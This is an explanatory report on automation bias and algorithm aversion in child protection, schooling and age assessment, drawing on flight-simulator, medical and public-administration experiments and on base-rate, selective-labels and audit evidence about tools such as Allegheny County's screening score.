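# Automation Bias in Decisions About Children and Young People

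## What is automation bias, and where does it enter decisions about young people?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong because it gives no warning, even when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong. It can occur when a person receives a computer's output, has other information to compare it with, and then makes the decision. Social workers, teachers, youth courts and immigration officers increasingly make decisions about children in this way, using a computer-generated score, warning, estimate or draft document. Systems that supply these are called decision aids.

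The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s, onboard computers were doing more and more of the flying, largely because human error had caused many accidents. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center to study whether the computers might also produce new kinds of error, testing people on simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two kinds. A commission error means acting on machine advice that is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a man sends off a job application with "manger" for "manager" because the spellchecker did not mark the word.

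Automation bias, under this definition, occurs only when there is "other available evidence". A driver who follows bad directions on an unsigned road at night has no such evidence, so the mistake is not automation bias. The evidence need not be in plain view, because Skitka also counts it as a commission error when someone follows an instruction without checking it against information within reach. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to organisations as well as individuals. This matters for public services because an agency can write a tool's output into its procedures.

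Complacency is related to automation bias and means monitoring a system less closely, as when a driver on cruise control is deep in conversation and stops glancing at the speedometer. If the car holds its speed, no error occurs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to doing several tasks at once, finds it in experts as well as novices, and treats it and automation bias as overlapping products of where people direct their attention. Alberdi (2009) thinks that researchers are too quick to use complacency as an explanation. People who miss what an alerting tool does not flag may be reasoning under uncertainty, and how they use the tool can vary with the case, their own skill and the tool's design. On this view, someone can examine an ambiguous case carefully and still let the lack of an alert decide her judgement, so telling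 her to pay more attention would not help much.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm do better overall. So a training course that dwells on a tool's failures could reduce over-reliance but cause aversion. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants, list distrust of automation as a bias alongside over-reliance and over-compliance. The same worker can show both errors through selective adherence, which means following machine advice mainly when it matches what she already believes.

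### The path of one referral

In an invented case, a primary school in an English town phones the council about Leah, who is nine. She has come to school hungry three times in a fortnight and has a bruise on her forearm. Her mother says Leah fell. Four years ago a neighbour reported shouting in the home, and the council took no action.

The phone call is a referral, a report to a child protection agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Even at this stage, software may transcribe the call or organise what the caller said. *AI in Social Work* (2026), a guide for social work students and so a weak source, credits AI with saving Washington DC's child welfare agency 45 minutes per intake.

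Next, a screener decides whether to screen the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. She has little time and little information. A risk score may appear on her screen, or an algorithm may have put the day's referrals in order. CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care* lists prioritising referrals and flagging patterns as things an algorithm might do, and adds that it must never replace professional judgement. Suppose the software fails to connect the file containing the neighbour's old report with Leah, so no flag comes up. If the screener takes the missing flag to mean a clean history when she could have found the file with a quick search, she has made an omission error.

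If she screens the referral in, a social worker visits, talks to Leah, and may meet the police and health staff to compare what they know. The social worker's preparation is now partly automated too. The British government issued its first AI guidance for social care in England in November 2026. According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), the uses it lists include transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching complex case histories and "identifying gaps in support". The last comes close to advising on what the family needs.

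The next step is the assessment, which in England can lead to no plan, a child in need plan (support for the family), a child protection plan (for a child at risk of significant harm), or a plan for a child whom the council looks after (Wilkins and Benett, *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, 2025). An AI tool may draft the assessment from a recording of the visit, and a manager then approves it. This check was fallible long before AI. Wilkins and Benett note that Lord Laming's 2003 report on the death of Victoria Climbié described supervision that often amounted to "rubber-stamping".

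If the council wants to remove Leah from home against her mother's wishes, a judge must decide. The court receives the social worker's written evidence, and the judge may never see a score or an alert. If a summary three stages earlier changed "the mother says she fell" to "she fell", that statement now appears in the evidence under the social worker's name.

### Four kinds of output

Leah's case mixes several sorts of machine output, and they differ in what a person can do to check them.

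A risk score ranks a person or family by the predicted chance of a specified future event. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see one when a referral comes in. In the UK, councils have used linked data to score and flag families for predicted debt, homelessness, ill health or future mistreatment of children, according to *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care*, from the Centre for Sociodigital Futures. A screener cannot check a score against the event it predicts, because the event has not happened yet, and even afterwards one family's outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. She can only judge whether the score fits what else she knows.

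An alert flags one event or pattern as needing attention. According to Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, new non-statutory standards in England call for AI products in schools to detect references to suicide, depression or self-harm, and spikes in night-time use. A teacher who receives an alert can talk to the pupil, but one who receives none has no prompt to check anything, so omission errors are a particular risk with alerts.

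Some tools estimate a present fact, such as a person's age, rather than forecast an outcome. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) describes software that estimates age from a photograph, for use when officers doubt that an asylum seeker is under 18. The department is testing it during 2026 and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027. An officer would use the software because no document establishes the person's age, and its output takes the same form as her own guess, which makes it easy to adopt. An estimate of "nineteen" looks exact, but even the best systems have an error margin of around 2.5 years near the boundary between 16 and 18.

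The newest kind of output is written text, produced by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and some note-taking tools. Social workers in many English councils use one such tool, Magic Notes, to write up conversations. Schools may use AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs, according to Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans*, but the guidance tells them not to let AI decide whether a pupil has such needs. A reader can compare each sentence of a draft with her memory of the meeting, which makes text seem the easiest output to check, but she can still miss what the draft leaves out.

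These kinds can overlap, because an LLM will also produce a number when asked. Wilkins and Benett gave ChatGPT twelve real, anonymised referrals from one English authority and asked for the probability of various next steps, such as the child coming into care within six months. They had put the same questions to 581 social workers. They scored the answers with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better and a fifty-fifty guess earns 0.50. ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The best social worker scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55. The model was GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, and twelve referrals is a very small sample. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a worker does better by ignoring the machine, because the average worker here scored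 only slightly better than a fifty-fifty guess.

### How many services use these tools

The best recent figures for England come from the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), based on a November 2025 survey of heads of data or digital in children's services. Of 151 authorities, 110 replied, and 87 of those (79%) used AI in children's services. Nearly all of the 87 used Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant. Forty-six had Magic Notes, about 42% of all the authorities that replied. This figure is more informative because an authority must buy Magic Notes separately. Only four authorities had an AI strategy specific to children's services, although 43 had one for the whole council and 82 had guidance for staff.

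Councils' use of predictive systems is much harder to count. The Centre for Sociodigital Futures repeats a figure of 53 UK councils using them in child and family welfare, but attributes it only to "one study" and gives no year, so it cannot serve as a current total. In the Local Government Association's survey, only one authority named Xantura, a company that supplies predictive systems to councils. This is weak evidence that few councils use such systems, because the question was about data processing in general and 32 authorities ticked "other". CYP Now's *AI in children's services* reports a separate survey in which 85% of councils were using or exploring AI. Of that group, 22% used predictive AI and 70% used systems that generate text or images, but those figures cover all council services. Counting is also difficult because one council may call a system a dashboard while another calls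 it predictive analytics.

The sources agree on the broad pattern. *AI in local government* (2026), from the University of Birmingham, finds that councils use AI most often for note-taking, transcription and translation, and that prediction is among a range of less common uses. techUK, the trade body for the technology industry, told the government in May 2026 that most uses in children's social care were "low-risk, supportive tasks" such as summarising case records. Its description of the tasks is probably right, but its members sell these products, and the risk of summarising a child's history depends on what the next reader does with the summary.

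The Department for Education also has "limited information" on how councils use the technology in practice, according to its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (March 2026). The possible scale is clearer for age decisions. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, cites official statistics covering 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026.

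### When everyone follows the advice

Almost no agency in this field claims to let a machine decide. A machine formally decides when its output takes effect without any human act, for example if software closed every referral below a certain score. The Home Office states that an officer will always make the decision in age estimation. But an officer can sign every decision without ever making an override, meaning a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, and the young person then gets the same outcome as if the machine had decided. The stakes at the border are high because the first decision controls access to later ones. Someone whom officers treat as an adult there may get no fuller assessment from a local authority. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, calls this the gatekeeping of child protection.

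An agency can reach this point without anyone choosing it. If Leah's screener has an aid that is right on 95 of every 100 referrals, and a proper check takes twenty minutes, checking all 100 takes her 33 hours and finds at most five errors, or nearly seven hours of work for each. She might check everything in the first month and then only the referrals that look odd, which is a sensible use of her time. After a year of finding the aid right, fewer referrals look odd to her. If she overrides the aid and a child comes to harm, the decision was hers alone, whereas if she agrees with it, she can point to the tool. Her manager sees referrals clearing faster and gives her more of them, until the twenty-minute check no longer fits into her day, even though the written policy still makes the decision hers.

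Experiments support at least the first part of this explanation. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), a study of automation bias among the US military and the general public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when an aid's accuracy was consistently high than when it varied. If the same holds in child protection, a more accurate tool will make fewer wrong recommendations, but people will be less likely to catch those that remain.

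A high rate of agreement does not prove that any of this has happened. A screener who reads every file and agrees with a good tool 95 times in 100 is doing her job, but her record may look just like the record of a colleague who reads nothing and clicks "accept". Their decisions differ only on the referrals where the tool was wrong and the file showed it.

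## How often do people follow wrong machine advice, and why?

A researcher needs cases with known answers, and an aid that is wrong on some of them, to distinguish screeners who check the advice from those who simply accept it. The simplest measure of over-reliance is the error rate when the advice is wrong minus the error rate on the same cases with no advice. Subtracting the second rate accounts for the difficulty of the cases, since those that software gets wrong are often hard for people too. If screeners misjudge 60% of such cases with the aid and 50% without it, the aid accounts for 10 percentage points of the error rate and the difficulty of the cases accounts for the other 50.

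Some studies also record people's first answers before showing them the advice. Researchers can then count how many right answers people keep when the advice is wrong, and how many wrong answers they correct when the advice is right. Researchers need both counts because a person could score perfectly on the first by always ignoring the advice, or on the second by always following it.

Suppose three screeners, Ann, Beth and Cara, judge the same 100 referrals on their own, and all three get the same 70 right. Then they see advice from an aid that gets 80 right. The aid disagrees with them on 30 referrals, of which they got 10 right and the aid got 20 right. It agrees with them on the other 70, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. Ann always follows the aid, Beth never changes her mind, and Cara goes back to the file whenever she and the aid disagree.

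| | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice | Extra errors where the aid is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 50 points | 80 |
| Beth | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 points | 70 |
| Cara | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 10 points | 83 |

Ann does better than Beth, so trusting this aid is better than ignoring it. But Cara had the same files as Ann and kept eight of the ten right answers, so the files held evidence that the advice was wrong in those eight cases. Ann's errors on them are therefore over-reliance. Had the files held no such evidence, her trust would have been fully justified. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would see 80 against 83 and probably not worry. Beth's 20 uncorrected errors are algorithm aversion. Neither measure counts the ten referrals on which the aid and the screeners make the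 same mistake.

### The flight simulator

Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flight task in which omission errors with and without an aid can be compared by simple subtraction. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered the red zone or the plane passed a marker. There were 100 such events over eight short flights. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

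On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), and those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. That is a gain of about 0.13 correct responses per event with good advice and a loss of about 0.52 per failure, so the aid would have stopped helping overall if it had failed on about one event in five. This assumes that students would have trusted a worse aid just as much, which they might not have done.

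So a tool can be useful even when its users show a high rate of automation bias. In a flight simulator, the errors it prevents can offset the errors it causes, because one missed gauge is much like another. In child protection, those errors affect different children, and a family harmed by the tool doesn't benefit when it prevents errors in other cases.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can often confirm the right answer with a biopsy or later records. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was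 right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These numbers show that experts are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but they overstate the harm those suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so some of the gap between their results with right and wrong advice comes from the help that right advice gave them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

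*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, provides the missing baseline by first testing readers without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with it. This omission effect of 32 points, in readers with a median of 14 years' experience, is close to the 38 points among Skitka's students.

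Another of the study's results, however, suggests that the readers did not simply obey the AI. Among healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. Obeying it would have lowered that share. But everyone read without AI first and with it second, so the study cannot rule out that readers had become more reluctant to call anything cancer by the second round. That would both lower detection and raise the number of healthy cases cleared.

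The best-known experiment with an LLM took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which has since been surpassed by newer models. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

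Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The lower score is an average over six cases, only three of which came with wrong advice, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. This trial also compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap comes from losing the help of correct advice.

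Sánchez points out that the result cannot show what the training did, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Untrained doctors might have scored even lower. Some of the same researchers later tested behavioural nudges as a remedy in a 2026 trial.

None of these results shows how often wrong advice overturned a right first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases, and the effect it found looks much smaller. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. The model was accurate on about half of the images and well off on many of the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that one kind of DNA test requires.

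In 67 of the 560 aided readings, an expert crossed that threshold to side with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a wrong first answer and 38 overturned a right one. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an older review found across other medical specialties. But the 560 include readings where the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong, and in those an expert could not have dropped a right answer for wrong advice. The rate must have been higher among the remaining readings.

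Some of the 38 may have crossed the threshold even without the AI. People who estimate a percentage by eye often give a different number the second time, and no group repeated the task without help to show how much difference this made.

At the threshold, then, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage shrank, from 13.55 points to 11.74 when they had no time limit. The same aid can improve estimates overall and worsen decisions that depend on a threshold. A child protection agency that accepts referrals only above a certain level of concern would need to measure both effects.

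Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, now a very old model, and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why access helped so little, but the doctors may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression.

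### Not looking, or looking and deferring

A person who follows wrong machine advice may have failed to check accessible evidence against it, or may have known of that evidence and followed the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), a philosophical article, calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. It treats the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as giving up one's own judgement to the machine.

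In Leah's case, a screener who never opens the neighbour's old report because no flag came up shows the weak form. The strong form is when a screener reads the report, finds it worrying and still closes the referral because the score is low. The two forms need different remedies, because putting the old report at the top of the screen would help the first screener but do little for the second.

Skitka tried to separate the two with three written scenarios, given to 70, 69 and 61 students. In one, a pilot's computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the student must choose which to shut down. The other two involve an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. Each student made a series of choices, and Skitka stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were for each one, for example 50% and 80%. She scored a choice for the computer as +1 and one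 for the gauges as −1. If people discount gauges because they trust computers, the average score should be well above zero.

The students' average preference for one source over the other was close to zero, at 0.01 for the plane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her simulator, where people followed wrong machine advice, came from not checking the gauges, since people who saw both sources showed no general preference for the machine. In the plane scenario, however, the students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and one towards the gauges.

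The scenarios also revealed a bias toward action. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, people tended to side with the one that recommended action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The tendency was strongest in the reactor scenario when doing nothing might release radiation. A screener who fears missing an abused child is in a similar position, so she may follow a high score more readily than a low one. This is only a guess based on students' responses to an imagined reactor, but it suggests that studies of risk scores should report overrides of high and low scores separately.

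Skitka's explanation may not fully apply to mammograms, which need interpretation. Her gauges were easy to read, and she told people exactly how much to trust them. Dratsch's radiologists had the image in front of them in every case but still gave many wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong, which is hard to explain by a failure to look. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and, on the cancers that the AI missed, recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why detection fell by nearly half.

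The more ambiguous the evidence, the more easily people can examine it and still defer to the machine. A bruise with a plausible explanation is ambiguous, more like the mammogram than the gauge. This also fits Alberdi's doubts about complacency as an explanation for why people defer.

### Anchoring and time pressure

When the output is a number, people tend to move their own estimate towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring: a starting figure pulls later judgements towards itself, even when it is irrelevant or wrong. A common measure is the weight of advice,

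weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If an officer first guesses that a boy is 16, the software estimates 20, and she settles on 18, the weight she gave its estimate is (18 − 16) ÷ (20 − 16), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

In the pathology study, a statistical model of the experts' final estimates gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure 0.55. By comparison, Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice from other people. A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less strongly.

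Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half the images. Participants overturned right answers in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown. But those errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4, and the weight participants gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. With so few overturned answers, the study could easily have missed a difference in how often this happened.

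Other findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study, on AI predictions of students' performance, in which time limits made it harder for people to adjust away from the AI's prediction, and another in which people relied on automation less when time was short. A countdown also differs from the usual time pressure on child protection screeners. They seldom have to decide within ten seconds, but they have a queue of cases, and spending more time on one family leaves less for another.

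Experience partly protects people from following wrong machine advice. In the pathology study, people with more years in the field relied somewhat less on the AI, and in Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did. Confidence is a less reliable guide to who will resist. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident when they could see the AI's figure relied on it more.

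### Past accuracy and fear of blame

Lyell and Coiera found that errors are more common when an aid has been consistently accurate, which supports the idea that a good record makes people less watchful. Dratsch and colleagues applied the same idea in their experiment by making the first ten suggestions correct. But every radiologist saw those ten, so the study cannot show how much they affected the results.

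The students in Skitka's study thought the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. People can apparently believe that a machine makes mistakes and still act as if it doesn't. According to the text of Skitka's report, students who thought the aid was more reliable made fewer errors, but its table of correlations seems to show the opposite.

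Fear of blame might be the explanation most familiar to practitioners, but it has the least direct evidence. Skitka asked her students afterwards whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). However, students who had simply stopped checking might well have given the same answer, and the question was more about responsibility for monitoring than about blame. In a separate experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors.

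The law does not clearly favour following the machine's advice either. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. A worker could be wrong to think that agreeing is safer and still act on that belief. To test properly whether this belief leads people to follow advice, a researcher would have to vary the penalty for a failed override while keeping the advice the same. None of the experiments described here did so.

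### Advice that matches what people already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, however, reported no evidence of automation bias in their public administration experiments. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

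They then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction more often when it forecast poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. If this pattern, called selective adherence, carried over to child protection, a wrong high score would do the most damage to families whom workers already suspected, because human review would protect those families least.

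The first two experiments did not use civil servants. A third did, and it again found no automation bias, but it did not find selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and selective adherence may simply be weaker in professionals.

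In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing, Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Such officers could catch some of a machine's errors, but they would also tend to reject correct advice when their own judgment was wrong, so a fair algorithm would do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

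These studies answer a different question from the medical ones, so both sets of results can be right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. Skitka and Taib asked whether people do worse with a faulty machine than with no advice. If people followed wrong advice from machines and experts equally often, the answer to the first question would be no and the answer to the second would be yes. Sánchez cites an experiment that suggests this happens. Doctors received the same wrong advice under the name of either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice too readily. If so, replacing the algorithm with a human consultant would not remove the problem.

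### From simulated tasks to real casework

None of these experiments used social workers deciding about real children, who might follow wrong advice more or less often than the participants did. Researchers plant many errors to have enough to count, 12 in 40 in the Dratsch study and three in six in the study of doctors in Pakistan. People who meet that many errors may grow suspicious, so they might defer more to a tool that is wrong once a month. But participants lose nothing by being careless, while a social worker may lie awake worrying about a decision. She can also phone the school, ask a colleague or visit the home, which the participants could not do. Whether she does so depends on her caseload, and laboratory experiments don't reproduce that.

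Experiments also last hours or days, so they cannot show whether people still follow wrong suggestions after they have used the same tool for two years, learned its quirks and seen how their managers react to overrides.

Evidence from real clinics is thinner and more mixed. *Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drug treatment.

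*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. The trial looked for deference by testing whether software could tell the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of other doctors. The software did little better than chance, which suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. But if a doctor adopted the chatbot's view only in the few cases where it was wrong, which are the cases that matter for automation bias, the overall pattern of the notes would barely change.

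Every measure in this section also depends on knowing the right answer. Skitka had programmed the gauges, Taib and colleagues had pathology results or three years of follow-up, and the doctors in Pakistan had cases with known diagnoses. For most referrals to a child protection agency, nobody ever gets such an answer.

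## Why are wrong decisions about children hard to detect and to undo?

Suppose someone does know how every case turns out. In a hypothetical year, a child protection agency receives referrals about 10,000 children, 200 of whom later suffer serious harm. The agency's tool flags 1,000 of the children, including 100 of those 200.

| | Later seriously harmed | Not seriously harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
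| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate of serious harm, meaning how common it is in the whole group, is 2%. Of the flagged children, 10% later suffer serious harm, compared with 1.1% of the unflagged children, so the tool predicts harm better than chance. Yet nine in ten flags are false positives (cases wrongly flagged), and half the harmed children are false negatives (cases wrongly left unflagged). Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors, because the tool is right about 9,000 children, or 90%, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 98%.

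A worker who always follows the tool investigates 900 families where no serious harm would have occurred. That may be reasonable, since a one in ten chance of serious harm can justify a visit. The greater danger is that she treats the flag as a finding of harm and explains away any evidence against it that she sees at the home. She also misses the 100 harmed children whom the tool did not flag.

A worker who closes every unflagged referral is right 98.9% of the time. If she closes 450 a year, about five of those children will come to serious harm, and she may never hear about any of them. Her experience will seem to confirm that unflagged children are safe.

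Real figures can be just as lopsided. *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)* covers 24,963 children screened in Dutch emergency departments. The screening flagged 868, and experts diagnosed maltreatment in 102 children altogether. Even if the screening caught all 102, at least 766 of its flags (88%) were false. Including later reports to a child protection centre about children who had screened negative raised the total from 102 to 209. *The Number that Knocks* (17sog, 2026), a Substack newsletter and so a weak source, reports that a tool Los Angeles County piloted until 2014 produced 171 true flags and 3,829 false ones. The county dropped that tool and later adopted a different one after a more favourable pilot.

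The base rate also depends on what an agency counts. Pennsylvania received 39,486 reports of suspected child abuse in 2025 and substantiated 11.6% of them, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Shapiro Administration Continues to Support Child Welfare System and Keep Kids Safe*. The state recorded 45 deaths and 95 near-deaths, which together amount to about one for every 282 reports. Rarer outcomes are harder to flag without many false positives.

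### Outcomes that nobody sees

An agency could correct its tool and its workers if it learned how each case turned out, but it mostly learns about the families it investigates. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this the selective labels problem. A model should estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of an outcome Y for a child with record X. If its developers have outcomes only for children whom a screener screened in (D = 1), it estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead. The two can differ because the screener may use information from the phone call that is not in the record.

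Undetected harm can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the invented agency investigates all 1,000 flagged children and a random 900 of the 9,000 unflagged ones, and learns of harm only by investigating. It finds 100 harmed children in the first group and about 10 in the second. Going by its records, the tool caught 100 of 110 harmed children, or 91%. The true figure is 50%, because about 90 more harmed children are among the unflagged children the agency did not investigate. A real agency would learn of some of them later through hospitals or new referrals, but it could not assume that it would learn of all of them.

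Investigating can also change the outcome. A social worker's visit may make a child safer, so that a correct flag looks false. But if the tool predicts removal, a flag that prompts an investigation makes removal more likely, because an agency will rarely remove a child from a home it has never looked into.

Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017), in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*, tested one version of this feedback loop by following 825,763 American children for three years after a first report. If services inflate reporting by watching families closely, many children should have repeat reports only from mental health or social service staff, but fewer than 10% did. For families receiving services, Drake and colleagues estimated that the extra watching raised repeat reports by 4.54% at three months and 1.84% at three years. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system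 contact* is consistent with this. Among children with a known reporter for both the first referral and a later one, 94% had a later referral from a different source.

These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance by services explains most repeat referrals. They are weaker evidence about removal, which can result from an investigation but not from a second phone call alone. Different reporters may also be reacting to the same thing, such as visible poverty.

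### Removal in place of harm

The developer of a risk tool has to choose a recorded outcome for it to predict. Much harm is never recorded, and deaths are too rare to predict well. Allegheny County chose removal from home. Its tool scores neglect referrals from 1 to 20, but state law requires workers to investigate alleged abuse whatever the score. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County, 2019) describes the score as the likelihood that a child will later enter foster care. The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". A screener who reads the score as a forecast of harm will misunderstand it, because the tool predicts removal.

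In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and all sides have lawyers. This is only partly convincing, since the judge sees only families whom the agency has already investigated and taken to court. The department's hospital data are better evidence because they measure harm outside the agency's control. Among children with the top score, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, against 0.03% of those with the lowest score. The score therefore does carry information about such harm, although more than 99 in 100 top scorers had no such visit.

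Removal from the home is also too narrow a measure of whether a child is in danger. If a parent's drug use endangers a child, the right response may be to treat the parent rather than place the child in foster care. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that Allegheny's screeners consistently treated as high risk but that a model trained to predict removal missed. They warn that screeners who adopt the model's priorities could neglect children whom other kinds of help would protect. They also acknowledge that screeners can agree because they share a prejudice.

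### Past contact in place of risk

The most detailed outside examination of the Allegheny tool is *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The auditors had the county's data on referrals from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a version in use in 2021. They objected especially to "ever-in" features, which record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent who has been in the county jail will always trigger the jail feature, whatever she has changed in her life since. That feature applied to 65% of referred households with a Black member and 40% of other households.

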